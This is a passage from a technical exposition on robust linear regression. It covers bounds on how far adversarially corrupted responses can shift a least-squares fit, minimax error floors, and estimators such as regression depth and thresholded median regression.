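The weights $a_i$ give the exact shift in one coefficient for one data set. An analyst planning a study, or choosing a method before the data arrive, needs to know more generally how the worst shift grows with the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ and which properties of the inputs make it larger or smaller. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a bound that shows both, because it separates the size of the corruptions from the inputs of the corrupted cases.

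### Splitting the shift into two factors

First rescale the inputs to $z_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}x_i$. Their empirical covariance $\frac1n\sum_i z_iz_i^\top$ is the identity matrix, so $(v^\top z_i)^2$ averages exactly 1 over the data in every direction $v$ of unit length. The rescaling also turns the prediction norm of the shift into an ordinary length:

$$\|\Delta\|_{\mathrm{pred}} = \|\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\Delta\|_2 = \Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i\in S} b_i z_i\Big\|_2 = \max_{\|v\|_2=1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i\in S} b_i\,(v^\top z_i) .$$

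The last step holds because the length of a vector is its largest inner product with a unit vector. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the sum over $S$ gives

$$\|\Delta\|_{\mathrm{pred}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i\in S} b_i^2}\;\cdot\;\rho(S), \qquad \rho(S) = \max_{\|v\|_2=1}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(v^\top z_i)^2} .$$

The first factor involves only the corruptions and is at most $M\sqrt\varepsilon$, since it has $\varepsilon n$ terms of at most $M^2$ each. The second factor involves only the inputs. Since the squares average 1 over all the data, $\rho(S)^2$ is the largest share of the inputs' variation in any one direction that comes from the corrupted cases.

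In the five-case example with inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the mean squared input is 2, so the rescaled inputs are about −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. For the attack (−5, 0, 0, 0, 5), the first factor is $\sqrt{50/5} \approx 3.16$. The two end cases account for 80% of the variation in the inputs, so $\rho(S) = \sqrt{0.8} \approx 0.89$. The product is 2.83, which equals the prediction norm of a rise of 2 in the slope. The bound is exact because the corruptions in the two end cases are proportional to the inputs.

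For a known set $S$, $\rho(S)^2$ is easy to compute because it is the largest eigenvalue of the block of the hat matrix with rows and columns in $S$. It is at most the sum of the leverages in $S$, and when $S$ contains a single case $i$, it equals the leverage $h_i$.

### Four assumptions about the inputs

Without any assumptions, $\rho(S) \le 1$ because the corrupted cases can account for at most all of the variation, so the shift is at most $M\sqrt\varepsilon$.

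An adversary can attain this bound when a single input equals 1 for a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases and 0 for the rest. Only the cases with input 1 affect the coefficient, and adding $M$ to all their responses raises it by $M$. Predictions then change by $M$ for those cases and stay the same for the rest, so the root-mean-square change is exactly $M\sqrt\varepsilon$. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, use the same design to prove that no method can avoid an error of this order against an adversary who chooses which cases to corrupt.

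Indicator variables for small groups produce such designs in practice. Suppose the review site's model has an indicator for Ethiopian restaurants, and the 50 accounts in the fraud ring wrote all 50 ratings of Ethiopian restaurants in a dataset of 1,000 ratings. If they move each of their ratings by 4 stars, they move that coefficient by 4 stars and the predictions by $4\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.89$ stars in root mean square.

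Most inputs spread their variation more evenly. If fourth moments are at most $C$ in every direction, a second use of Cauchy-Schwarz, with a vector of ones, gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}1\cdot(v^\top z_i)^2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(v^\top z_i)^4} \;\le\; \sqrt{C\varepsilon} .$$

So $\rho(S) \le (C\varepsilon)^{1/4}$, and the shift is at most $C^{1/4}M\varepsilon^{3/4}$. The design with the indicator variable has $C = 1/\varepsilon$, so its bound is $M\sqrt\varepsilon$. A fourth-moment assumption therefore helps only if $C$ stays moderate.

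Using higher moments improves the exponent further. Let $m_k$ be the largest value of $(\frac1n\sum_i|v^\top z_i|^k)^{1/k}$ over unit vectors $v$. Hölder's inequality, which extends Cauchy-Schwarz to other powers, gives $\rho(S) \le m_k\,\varepsilon^{1/2-1/k}$ and hence a shift of at most $m_kM\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$. In *Robust Linear Regression*, Bakshi and Prasad (2020) call inputs with such a moment bound hypercontractive, and use Hölder's inequality to get the same exponent when the adversary may also alter inputs. Their bound has the size of the noise in place of the cap $M$, because they replace least squares with a robust estimator.

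For sub-Gaussian inputs every moment is finite, and there is a shortcut. The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. If $(v^\top z_i)^2/K^2$ has an average exponential of at most 2 over the whole data set, its average exponential over any $\varepsilon n$ cases is at most $2/\varepsilon$. Taking logarithms,

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon n}\sum_{i\in S}(v^\top z_i)^2 \;\le\; K^2\log\frac{2}{\varepsilon} ,$$

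which gives a shift of at most $KM\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(2/\varepsilon)}$.

| Assumption on the inputs | Bound on $\rho(S)$ | Bound on the shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1$ | $M\varepsilon^{1/2}$ |
| Fourth moments at most $C$ | $(C\varepsilon)^{1/4}$ | $C^{1/4}M\varepsilon^{3/4}$ |
| Bounded $k$-th moments | $m_k\,\varepsilon^{1/2-1/k}$ | $m_kM\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$ |
| Sub-Gaussian with constant $K$ | $K\sqrt{\varepsilon\log(2/\varepsilon)}$ | $KM\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(2/\varepsilon)}$ |

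The bounds differ greatly when $\varepsilon$ is small. Cutting the corrupted fraction from 1% to 0.01% divides the first bound by 10, the second by about 32, and the sub-Gaussian bound by about 73.

No proof that assumes only a bounded fourth moment can improve the exponent of 3/4. Suppose 1% of the rescaled inputs are ±3.76 and the rest are ±0.93, with the signs balanced. Their fourth moment is 2.74, below the Gaussian value of 3. An adversary who controls the responses at the extreme 1% can shift the fit by $0.01 \cdot 3.76M \approx 0.038M$, and the bound is $0.041M$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, moving the extreme inputs out in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-1/4}$ keeps the fourth moment bounded and the shift of order $M\varepsilon^{3/4}$.

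The moment conditions are also close to necessary. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) proves that if a variable has a bounded $q$-th moment, its mean over any event of probability $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\varepsilon^{-1/q}$. It also proves a near-converse. If this limit holds for all events at every $\varepsilon$, then every moment of order lower than $q$ is bounded. For capped corruptions, the worst shift is $M\varepsilon$ times the mean of $|v^\top z_i|$ over the worst $\varepsilon n$ cases. So if the worst shift shrinks like $\varepsilon^{3/4}$ as $\varepsilon$ falls, the inputs have bounded moments of every order below four.

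### How close the bounds come for Gaussian inputs

With Gaussian inputs and a sample much larger than the number of coefficients, we can calculate the true worst shift and compare it with the bounds. In any direction, $v^\top z_i$ then behaves like a standard Gaussian variable $g$. The best capped attack again moves the responses with the largest weights by $M$, and here the weights are proportional to $v^\top z_i$. Let $q$ be the threshold that $|g|$ exceeds with probability $\varepsilon$, and let $\varphi$ be the Gaussian density. The worst shift is

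$$M\,\mathbb{E}\big[|g|\,;\,|g|>q\big] = 2\varphi(q)\,M ,$$

where the expectation counts only outcomes with $|g|>q$. The largest share of variation that $\varepsilon n$ cases can carry is

$$\max_S\rho(S)^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[g^2\,;\,|g|>q\big] = \varepsilon + 2q\,\varphi(q) .$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the threshold is 1.645, and the most extreme tenth of the cases accounts for 44% of the variation. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the threshold is 2.576, and the most extreme hundredth accounts for 8.4%.

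| | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| True worst shift | 0.206M | 0.0289M |
| Cauchy-Schwarz with the exact $\rho(S)$ | 0.210M | 0.0291M |
| Fourth-moment bound ($C = 3$) | 0.234M | 0.0416M |
| Tenth-moment bound | 0.250M | 0.0314M |
| Sub-Gaussian bound ($K^2 = 8/3$) | 0.283M | 0.0376M |
| No assumption | 0.316M | 0.1M |

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality loosens the bound by less than 2% here. Equality would require each corruption to be proportional to $v^\top z_i$, whereas the capped attack makes all corruptions the same size. The gap is small because the inputs of the targeted cases are similar in size. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, their mean size is 2.06 and their root-mean-square size is 2.10.

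Nearly all the slack comes from bounding $\rho(S)$. A bound with a better exponent can still be looser at a particular $\varepsilon$, because its constant is also larger. The fourth-moment bound is tighter than both the tenth-moment and sub-Gaussian bounds at 10% corruption, but looser than both at 1%. An analyst with a specific corrupted fraction in mind should compute several bounds and take the smallest.

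Heavier tails increase the worst shift by a larger percentage when the corrupted fraction is small. For one input with Student's t distribution on five degrees of freedom, scaled to variance 1, the true worst shift is $0.224M$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is 9% above the Gaussian figure. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it is $0.0407M$, which is 41% above the Gaussian figure. The fourth-moment bound, with $C = 9$, gives $0.308M$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $0.0548M$ at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

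### Why the bound must cover every subset

If the adversary fixed $S$ before seeing the inputs, the corrupted cases would be a random sample of the data and would carry about a share $\varepsilon$ of the variation in each direction. Then $\rho(S) \approx \sqrt\varepsilon$, and the shift would be at most about $M\varepsilon$. An adversary can achieve a shift of this size in any model with an intercept by adding $M$ to every corrupted response. Choosing the cases based on their inputs roughly doubles the shift at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, from $0.1M$ to $0.206M$, and nearly triples it at $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

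A theorem about a typical subset does not protect against an adversary who chooses which responses to corrupt. In *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) define their conditions on the inputs as limits that hold for every subset of a given size. They call this necessary because the adversary can corrupt the subset on which the limit is worst.

There are a great many subsets. From 1,000 cases one can choose 100 in about $10^{140}$ ways. The usual proof is a union bound, which adds up the chances that each subset misbehaves. There are at most $(e/\varepsilon)^{\varepsilon n}$ subsets of size $\varepsilon n$. For one fixed subset and one fixed direction, with Gaussian inputs, the chance that the average of $(v^\top z_i)^2$ exceeds $t$ is at most

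$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\varepsilon n}{2}\,(t-1-\log t)\Big) .$$

For the sum of these chances to be small, $t$ must grow in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This gives $\rho(S)^2$ of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for every subset at once, the same order as in the table. The constants are loose, though. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound on the average square is about 15, but the true maximum in a large sample is 8.4.

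The proof must also cover every direction. A union bound over a grid of $9^p$ unit vectors, which represents all directions up to a constant factor, adds a term of order $p/n$ to the bound on $\rho(S)^2$. This term is unavoidable because an adversary can always include the case with the highest leverage, which is at least the average leverage $p/n$, so the worst $\rho(S)^2$ is at least $p/n$ for any distribution. For Gaussian inputs, the table's rate therefore requires $n$ to be at least of order $p/(\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon))$, and the union bound shows that this is also enough.

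Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022) quote a result for all sub-Gaussian inputs in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*. If n is of order $(p+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the average of $(v^\top z_i)^2$ over every subset of at least $\varepsilon n$ cases is at most of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in all directions $v$. The larger sample also gives resilience, which means that removing any $\varepsilon n$ cases barely changes the averages over the rest. Here the average of the squares stays within order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ of 1. The $\varepsilon$ in the sample size is squared because measuring an average to an accuracy of about $\varepsilon$ in p directions takes about $p/\varepsilon^2$ cases.

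The result that Awasthi and colleagues quote is sharper than the corresponding theorem of Bhatia and colleagues. For general sub-Gaussian inputs, that theorem limits the corrupted cases' share of the variation to order $\sqrt{\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. The shift would then be of order $M\varepsilon^{3/4}$ up to a logarithmic factor, which is hardly better than the bound with four moments. The theorem was enough for Bhatia and colleagues to show that an algorithm can tolerate some constant fraction of corruption, which was their purpose.

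Inputs with only four moments need more data, because a single case can be very extreme. Suppose each input vector is Gaussian, except that with probability $1/n$ it is multiplied by $n^{1/4}$. The fourth moments stay bounded as $n$ grows, but a sample of $n$ cases contains such a vector more often than not, and its leverage is about $p/\sqrt n$. The sample size $n$ must be of order $p^2/\varepsilon$ for this leverage to be no larger than the $\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$ in the fourth-moment bound. With ten coefficients and 10% corruption, that is on the order of 1,000 cases, compared with fewer than 100 for Gaussian inputs by the same rough count.

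The known sample size requirements grow quickly for higher moments. Bakshi and Prasad rely on samples of order $(p\log p)^{k/2}$ to make the sample's moments behave like the population's. For ten inputs, this is about 500 cases at $k = 4$ and 6 million at $k = 10$.

An analyst can relax this requirement by leaving out the extreme cases. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, prove that when $k$-th moments are bounded and $n$ is at least $p^{1.5}/\varepsilon + p/\varepsilon^2$, the means of some set of $(1-\varepsilon)n$ cases shift by at most order $\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$ when any further $\varepsilon n$ cases are removed. Their proof excludes the cases with unusually long input vectors. In a regression with clean inputs, an analyst can exclude the same cases before fitting. Selecting cases by their inputs alone does not bias least squares, because the linear model holds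 at every input, but it reduces precision, because extreme inputs are the most informative.

### Wang's proof by the triangle inequality

Wang (2021), in *Robust Linear Regression via Least Squares*, proves in a three-page note that least squares has an error of order $\varepsilon^{0.75}$ when the inputs have bounded fourth moments and no response moves by more than 1. The exponent is the same as in the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, but the proof takes a different route. It starts from the triangle inequality:

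$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}b_iz_i\Big\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\|z_i\|_2 .$$

Wang then shows that the probability of an input vector being longer than $t$ is of order $1/t^4$, and uses this to bound the sum of the $\varepsilon n$ largest lengths. The final bound is $\varepsilon^{0.75}$ times an unspecified polynomial in the number of coefficients, the moment constant and $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

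We can make the dependence on the number of coefficients explicit. If the fourth moments are at most $C$ in every direction, Cauchy-Schwarz applied to each pair of coordinates shows that $\|z_i\|_2^4$ averages at most $Cp^2$. Hölder's inequality then gives

$$\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\|z_i\|_2 \;\le\; C^{1/4}\sqrt p\;M\varepsilon^{3/4} ,$$

which is $\sqrt p$ times the earlier bound.

The extra factor arises because the triangle inequality allows for all the corrupted inputs pointing in the same direction. Gaussian vectors with 100 coordinates are nearly perpendicular to each other, so their sum is much shorter than the sum of their lengths. With 100 coordinates and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the right-hand side of the triangle inequality is about $1.1M$ for the worst set. That is more than five times the true worst shift, and more than three times the bound of $0.316M$ that needs no assumption.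 Cauchy-Schwarz avoids this loss because it is applied after fixing a direction $v$, so only the components along $v$ are summed.

With a single input the ranking reverses, because all its values lie along one line. The triangle inequality is then exact for a capped attack, while Cauchy-Schwarz overestimates the shift by the 2% seen earlier. Wang's proof is also short, uses only standard facts, and gives the right power of $\varepsilon$ for a fixed number of coefficients. However, the note sets both the corruption cap and the noise level to 1, so it does not show which of the two the shift depends on.

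### The cap matters, not the noise level

The bounds on the shift all scale with the cap $M$, and none of them involves the noise level $\sigma$. The seriousness of the corruption depends on the ratio $M/\sigma$.

The running example is a large data set with Gaussian inputs, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $M = 20\sigma$. The worst shift is $0.206 \cdot 20\sigma \approx 4.1\sigma$ in prediction norm. The fourth-moment bound gives $4.7\sigma$, and the bound without assumptions gives $6.3\sigma$. An adversary who cannot choose which responses are corrupted can still cause a shift of $2\sigma$ in a model with an intercept by adding $20\sigma$ to every corrupted response.

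A shift of $4.1\sigma$ adds about $17\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error on a fresh case, on top of the $\sigma^2$ that no predictor can remove. The noise part of the estimation error is only about $0.1\sigma$ with ten coefficients and 1,000 cases, and more data would reduce it but not the shift. Changing a single response by $20\sigma$ at a case of average leverage shifts the fit by $0.06\sigma$, which is comparable to the noise part.

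If $M$ were equal to $\sigma$, the worst shift at 10% corruption would be $0.2\sigma$, and few analysts would need a special method. If more precise measurement of the responses halves $\sigma$ while $M$ stays the same, the shift is unchanged in stars or degrees but doubles to $8.3\sigma$. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two data sets that have the same corrupted fraction. Least squares does about as well as can be expected when the noise is comparable to the range of the true predictions, but it fails badly when the noise is much smaller than that range, even though a far better fit is possible in principle. Trimming is meant to achieve that better fit by reducing the first factor from the scale of $M$ to the scale of $\sigma$.

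### Clipping responses to a known range

An adversary who can change responses by any amount can move a least-squares fit arbitrarily far, so the first defence is to cap the size of each change. If honest responses always lie between two known limits, the analyst can do this by clipping, which replaces any response outside the limits with the nearer limit. Clipping leaves honest responses unchanged, and a corrupted response can then differ from its honest value by at most the width of the range. The bounds above therefore apply with $M$ equal to that width.

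The width $M$ can be far larger than $\sigma$. Suppose a model predicts the temperature at a weather station with $\sigma = 2$ degrees, and readings there run from −5 to 35 degrees. Clipping to that range gives $M = 40$ degrees, or $20\sigma$, as in the running example, so the shift is at most about 8 degrees.

The real damage depends on the direction of the attack, because a response near one end of the range can move a long way only towards the other end. Suppose a single Gaussian input with variance 1 has slope $\beta$, the noise is negligible, and the analyst clips responses at $\pm3\beta$. The cap is then $M = 6\beta$, and for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the worst-shift formula allows $1.24\beta$. An adversary who wants to flatten the slope takes the most extreme tenth of the inputs, records their high responses as $-3\beta$ and records their low ones as $3\beta$. The slope falls by

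$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[g^2+3|g|\,;\,|g|>q\big] = (0.44+0.62)\,\beta \approx 1.06\beta ,$$

so the fitted slope is slightly negative. An adversary who wants to steepen it can raise it by only $(0.62-0.44)\beta = 0.18\beta$, because the extreme inputs already have extreme responses. So even after clipping, false responses in a tenth of the data are enough to erase a strong relationship, although they can hardly exaggerate it.

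*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) relies on rewards having a known range in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each round, least squares predicts the total reward of an episode. An adversary controls a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the episodes but can report only rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The paper proves that the mean squared error of the predictions is at most of order $\varepsilon$, plus a term that vanishes as the number of episodes grows. This is the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate in prediction norm. Like the first row of the table of bounds, it needs no moment assumption, only inputs of bounded length.

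The cap on a total is much larger than the cap on a single step, and the paper's bound grows with the length of the longest likely episode. If each episode continues after every step with probability 0.99, the expected total reward is at most 100. But for 10,000 episodes, the paper's formula limits the longest to about 1,400 steps, with a 1% chance that the limit fails, so a false total could be as large as about 1,400.

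The limits must come from outside the data, because a single false response can stretch the range of the recorded responses without bound. When no outside range is known, the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues first discards the $\varepsilon n$ responses that are largest in absolute value. No surviving response can then exceed the largest honest one in absolute value. If one did, it and all $\varepsilon n$ discarded responses would be false, which is more than the adversary was allowed. This step caps the corruption, but it may discard honest cases because of their responses, which can bias a least-squares fit to the rest.

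## The error that no estimator can avoid

With 10% corruption, Gaussian inputs and a cap of 20σ, an adversary can shift a least-squares fit by 4.1σ. A better method can reduce this error, but only to a certain limit, because an adversary can make data from one slope look exactly like data from another. The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee, up to a constant factor. For Gaussian inputs and an adversary that chooses where to corrupt the data, this rate is of order σε once the sample is large, regardless of the cap.

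### Two slopes that produce the same data

Liu and colleagues prove the lower bound on the error using a single standard Gaussian input and two possible models. In the first, the slope is 0 and the response is noise with variance 1. In the second, the slope is α, which is below 1/2, and the noise has variance $1-\alpha^2$, so the response again has variance 1. The input and the response each have the same distribution in both models, and only their correlation differs (0 or α).

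The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest probability with which we must alter a draw from one to turn it into a draw from the other. To bound it, first average the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities under the second truth. This gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D = -\tfrac12\log(1-\alpha^2) < 0.58\,\alpha^2 \quad\text{for } \alpha<\tfrac12 .$$

Pinsker's inequality says that the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which here is below $0.54\alpha$. (Liu and colleagues bound $D$ by $\alpha^2/2$, which is slightly too small, but the argument only needs a distance below α.)

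The inputs have the same distribution whether the true slope is 0 or α, so the adversary needs to alter only the responses. Suppose the true slope is 0 and the adversary may corrupt a fraction ε = α of the n responses. It alters each response with a probability that depends on the input, chosen so that the altered data are a sample from the distribution with slope α. This takes fewer than $0.54\alpha n$ alterations on average, and in a large sample the total almost never exceeds $\alpha n$.

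No estimator can use this sample to distinguish a slope of 0 with corrupted data from a slope of α with clean data. For any estimate, the errors in the two cases add up to at least α, so one of them is at least α/2. The noise level is between 0.87 and 1 in both cases, so the unavoidable error is of order σε. More data do not help, because the two cases produce the same distribution at every sample size.

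The attack needs fewer alterations than the proof allows. For small α, the exact distance is about α/π, so turning a slope of 0 into one of 0.1 takes about 32 false responses in 1,000.

An adversary can also raise the floor by disguising both truths. Suppose the slope is either $b$ or $-b$, with noise level σ in both cases. The adversary replaces some responses $y$ with $-y$, until a response of either sign is equally likely at every input. The data are then the same under both truths, and any estimate is wrong by at least $b$ under one of them. At input $x$ the two honest distributions are $N(bx,\sigma^2)$ and $N(-bx,\sigma^2)$, and their total variation distance is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is smaller in size than $b|x|/\sigma$. Averaging over $x$ gives $\frac2\pi\arctan(b/\sigma)$. The adversary has to cover only half of this distance, because it moves each truth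 to the midpoint, so a corrupted fraction ε is enough for

$$b = \sigma\tan(\pi\varepsilon) .$$

At ε = 0.1 the floor is 0.32σ, so in the example with a cap of 20σ, no method can improve on the worst case of least squares by more than a factor of about 13. The floor grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2 because, as Chen and colleagues explain, if half of the responses follow one line and half follow another, it is impossible to tell from the data which line is the true one.

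### Gao's rate

The floor of order σε ignores sampling noise, which limits accuracy even when nobody tampers. Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, combines the two. Gao works with Huber's contamination model, in which a draw from an arbitrary distribution replaces each whole case, including its input, with probability ε. For Gaussian inputs, the minimax rate in prediction norm is

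$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac pn}+\varepsilon\right) .$$

The estimator that reaches this rate uses the signs of the residuals instead of their sizes, so a false response of a million counts the same as a false response of ten. For a candidate β and a direction $v$, it computes the share of cases in which $v^\top x$ and the residual have the same sign. At the true coefficients this share is about one half in every direction, because the noise is as likely to be positive as negative. At wrong coefficients the share is much lower in some direction. The regression depth of β is its lowest share over all directions, and Gao chooses the β with the greatest depth. Altering $\varepsilon n$ responses changes each share by at most ε, so the method also works against an adversary who chooses which responses to corrupt.

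For the lower bound, Gao uses a general theorem by Chen, Gao and Ren. It says that the error under contamination is at least of the order of the clean minimax error, and also at least of the order of the largest gap between two parameters whose data distributions lie within $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ of each other in total variation. At that distance the adversary can choose contaminating distributions $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ such that

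$$(1-\varepsilon)P_1+\varepsilon Q_1 = (1-\varepsilon)P_2+\varepsilon Q_2 ,$$

by using $Q_1$ to supply whatever $P_2$ has in excess of $P_1$, and the reverse.

The two terms in the rate are equal when $\varepsilon = \sqrt{p/n}$, or $\sqrt{np}$ corrupted cases. With ten coefficients and 1,000 cases, that is 100 corrupted cases. Below this number, an optimal method has an error of the same order as on clean data. Above it, the corruption term dominates, and collecting more data at the same corrupted fraction barely improves the guarantee.

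### When large inputs lower the floor

Until 2026 many statisticians believed that the same rate applied if the inputs were clean and the adversary could not choose which responses to corrupt. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that it does not. For standard Gaussian inputs and their random-location adversary, who corrupts each response with probability ε, the minimax rate is

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac pn}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\log(n\varepsilon^2/p+e)}}\right) .$$

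The $e$ inside the logarithm only keeps the denominator from falling below 1. For a small constant ε, the second term now goes to zero as $n/p$ grows, so the estimated coefficients approach their true values even though a fixed share of the responses remains corrupted.

The reason is easiest to see with one input. If 10% of the responses near a given value of $x$ are false, the adversary shifts the median response most by putting all the false values on one side. The median then moves to the 56th percentile of the honest responses, which is 0.14σ from the centre, however extreme the false values are. The slope is the response divided by the input, so this shift causes an error of 0.14σ in the slope at $x = 1$, but only 0.047σ at $x = 3$.

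Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore discard every case with $|x|$ below a threshold $t$ and fit the rest by median regression, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals. Up to a constant, the error is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{t}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,e^{-t^2/2}}+\varepsilon\right) .$$

Raising $t$ shrinks the effect of the corruption but leaves fewer cases, since only roughly $ne^{-t^2/2}$ inputs exceed the threshold. Choosing $t = \sqrt{\tfrac12\log(n\varepsilon^2+e)}$ keeps the sampling term small and reaches the minimax rate for $p=1$.

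With a million cases and ε = 0.1, this threshold is 2.15, and about 32,000 cases (3%) remain. Discarding the rest halves the worst shift in a median regression, from 0.11σ to 0.055σ, and the sampling error is still only about 0.003σ.

With least squares, large inputs were the adversary's best targets, because a false response there shifts the fit most. Here the median limits the effect of any false response, and the adversary cannot concentrate its corruptions on the large inputs, so these become the most valuable cases in the data.

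With many inputs, selecting the cases with the longest input vectors does not work, because few vectors are much longer than the rest. In 100 dimensions, the length of a standard Gaussian vector is about 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Diakonikolas and colleagues apply the threshold separately in each direction, modifying regression depth so that only cases with $|v^\top x| \ge t$ count for direction $v$. A case that is unremarkable in one direction may be extreme in another, so the method can still use the whole data set. It also works when ε is unknown, because Lepski's method, a standard technique, can choose the threshold from the data.

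The improvement is real but slow. At ε = 0.1, ignoring the constants in both rates:

| Cases per coefficient, $n/p$ | Gao's rate | Rate with clean inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 0.110σ | 0.056σ | 1.9 times |
| $10^6$ | 0.101σ | 0.034σ | 3.0 times |

Halving the corruption term again from its value in the second row would take about $10^{18}$ cases per coefficient, because the gain depends on the square root of a logarithm.

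Heavier-tailed inputs speed this up because they include more large values. For inputs with Laplace tails, which fall off like $e^{-|x|/2}$ instead of $e^{-x^2/2}$, the corruption term is ε divided by the logarithm rather than by its square root. For least squares, by contrast, heavier tails increased the worst shift.

None of this helps in estimating an intercept, because its input equals 1 in every case and there are no large values to select. Estimating an intercept amounts to estimating a mean from corrupted data. Chen and colleagues use this reduction to show that a random-location adversary can force an error of order σε when the inputs are arbitrary. At ε = 0.1, the error floor for an intercept is 0.14σ, the same as the worst shift in the median. With enough data, an analyst could therefore learn almost perfectly how ratings change with distance and still misjudge the average rating.

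### Why the two-slope argument fails here

The proof by Liu and colleagues also uses clean Gaussian inputs, yet its floor never shrinks, because its adversary can choose where to alter responses. To make a slope of 0 look like a slope of 0.1, an adversary needs to alter almost no responses near $x = 0$, about 4% at $|x| = 1$ and 12% at $|x| = 3$. Liu and colleagues' adversary can spread its corruptions in this way. The adversary of Diakonikolas and colleagues has a share ε at every input, which is more than it needs at small inputs and too little at large ones, and it cannot use the surplus from small inputs at large ones.

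Suppose two slopes differ by δ. At input $x$ the means of the honest responses then differ by $\delta|x|$, and with ε = 0.1 the adversary can make the two slopes indistinguishable there only if $\delta|x|$ is at most 0.28σ. If the slopes differ by 0.1σ, the adversary can do this for every input up to 2.8 in size. About 0.5% of Gaussian inputs are larger, and their responses provide evidence of the true slope. A sample of 1,000 has about 5 such inputs, which may be too few to tell the slopes apart, but a sample of a million has more than 5,000. As the sample grows, two slopes remain indistinguishable only if they are so close together that hardly any input in the sample is large enough to separate them. The square root of the logarithm arises because the largest of $n$ Gaussian inputs is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

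With p inputs, the lower bound requires more than two candidates. Diakonikolas and colleagues use at least $2^p$ coefficient vectors that point in well-separated directions, and they show that an adversary can disguise many Gaussian distributions at once with about as much corruption as it takes to disguise the two with the most distant means. By Fano's inequality, no method can reliably pick the right candidate unless the data carry information of order p, the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each case supplies a little information, and only when its input is large in a relevant direction. This is why the rate depends on $n/p$.

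An error of order σε is again unavoidable if the corruption rate may vary with the input and only has to average ε, because the adversary can then concentrate on large inputs. For ε = 0.1, the construction that Diakonikolas and colleagues use makes slopes of about 0.19σ and −0.19σ indistinguishable. The faster rate would apply if malware infected users' machines at random, but not if machines that report extreme inputs were more likely to be infected. An analyst who sees only the final data set would struggle to tell these two situations apart.

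Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*, claimed that the lower bounds are the same whether an adversary contaminates both inputs and responses or only the responses. The theorem behind this claim is wrong, because it covers exactly the model in which Diakonikolas and colleagues achieve the faster rate. They traced the mistake to the contaminated distribution in the proof, which changes the distribution of the inputs. Two Gaussian linear models differ most at large inputs, so a contamination that hides the difference has to add cases there, which an adversary limited to responses cannot do. Chinot's broader conclusion still holds for linear regression, because an adversary who may corrupt any $\varepsilon n$ responses can vary the corruption rate with the input. Dalalyan and Thompson had supported the optimality of their estimator with Gao's lower bound,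 which allows false inputs and so does not directly apply to their setting. The varying-rate construction also supplies the proof they were missing.

Diakonikolas and colleagues compare seven contamination models. The strongest one in which the error can go to zero while ε stays constant has clean inputs and a fixed contamination rate at every input. Oblivious corruption is weaker, and *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) notes that it permits accurate estimation even when most responses are false.

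Judging the accuracy of an estimate can be harder than computing it. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) considers an analyst who does not know ε and wants an interval that contains the true slope with high probability. If the corruption may depend on the inputs, clean data with a slope of 0 can have the same distribution as data with a slope of 0.07 and 40% corruption. A valid interval has to cover both slopes, so it cannot shrink below a fixed length, however large the sample. The analyst therefore needs an upper limit on ε from outside the data.

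### The cost of computing the better estimate

Maximising the modified regression depth requires searching over all directions, which is infeasible when p is large. Median regression on the full data is fast, but its error is of order $\sigma(\sqrt{p/n}+\varepsilon)$, Gao's rate. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no fast method does substantially better.

Their main evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms, which work from approximate averages instead of individual cases. Such an algorithm submits a bounded function of the input and the response, and receives the function's average to within some tolerance τ. An average over $n$ cases is accurate to about $1/\sqrt n$, so a tolerance of τ corresponds to roughly $1/\tau^2$ cases. Many standard methods fit this description, including gradient descent.

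Suppose such an algorithm is to guarantee an error of δσ, where δ is well below ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, when p is large enough, it needs either a number of queries that is exponential in a power of p, or a tolerance so small that it corresponds to at least

$$p^{\,c\,(\varepsilon/\delta)^2}$$

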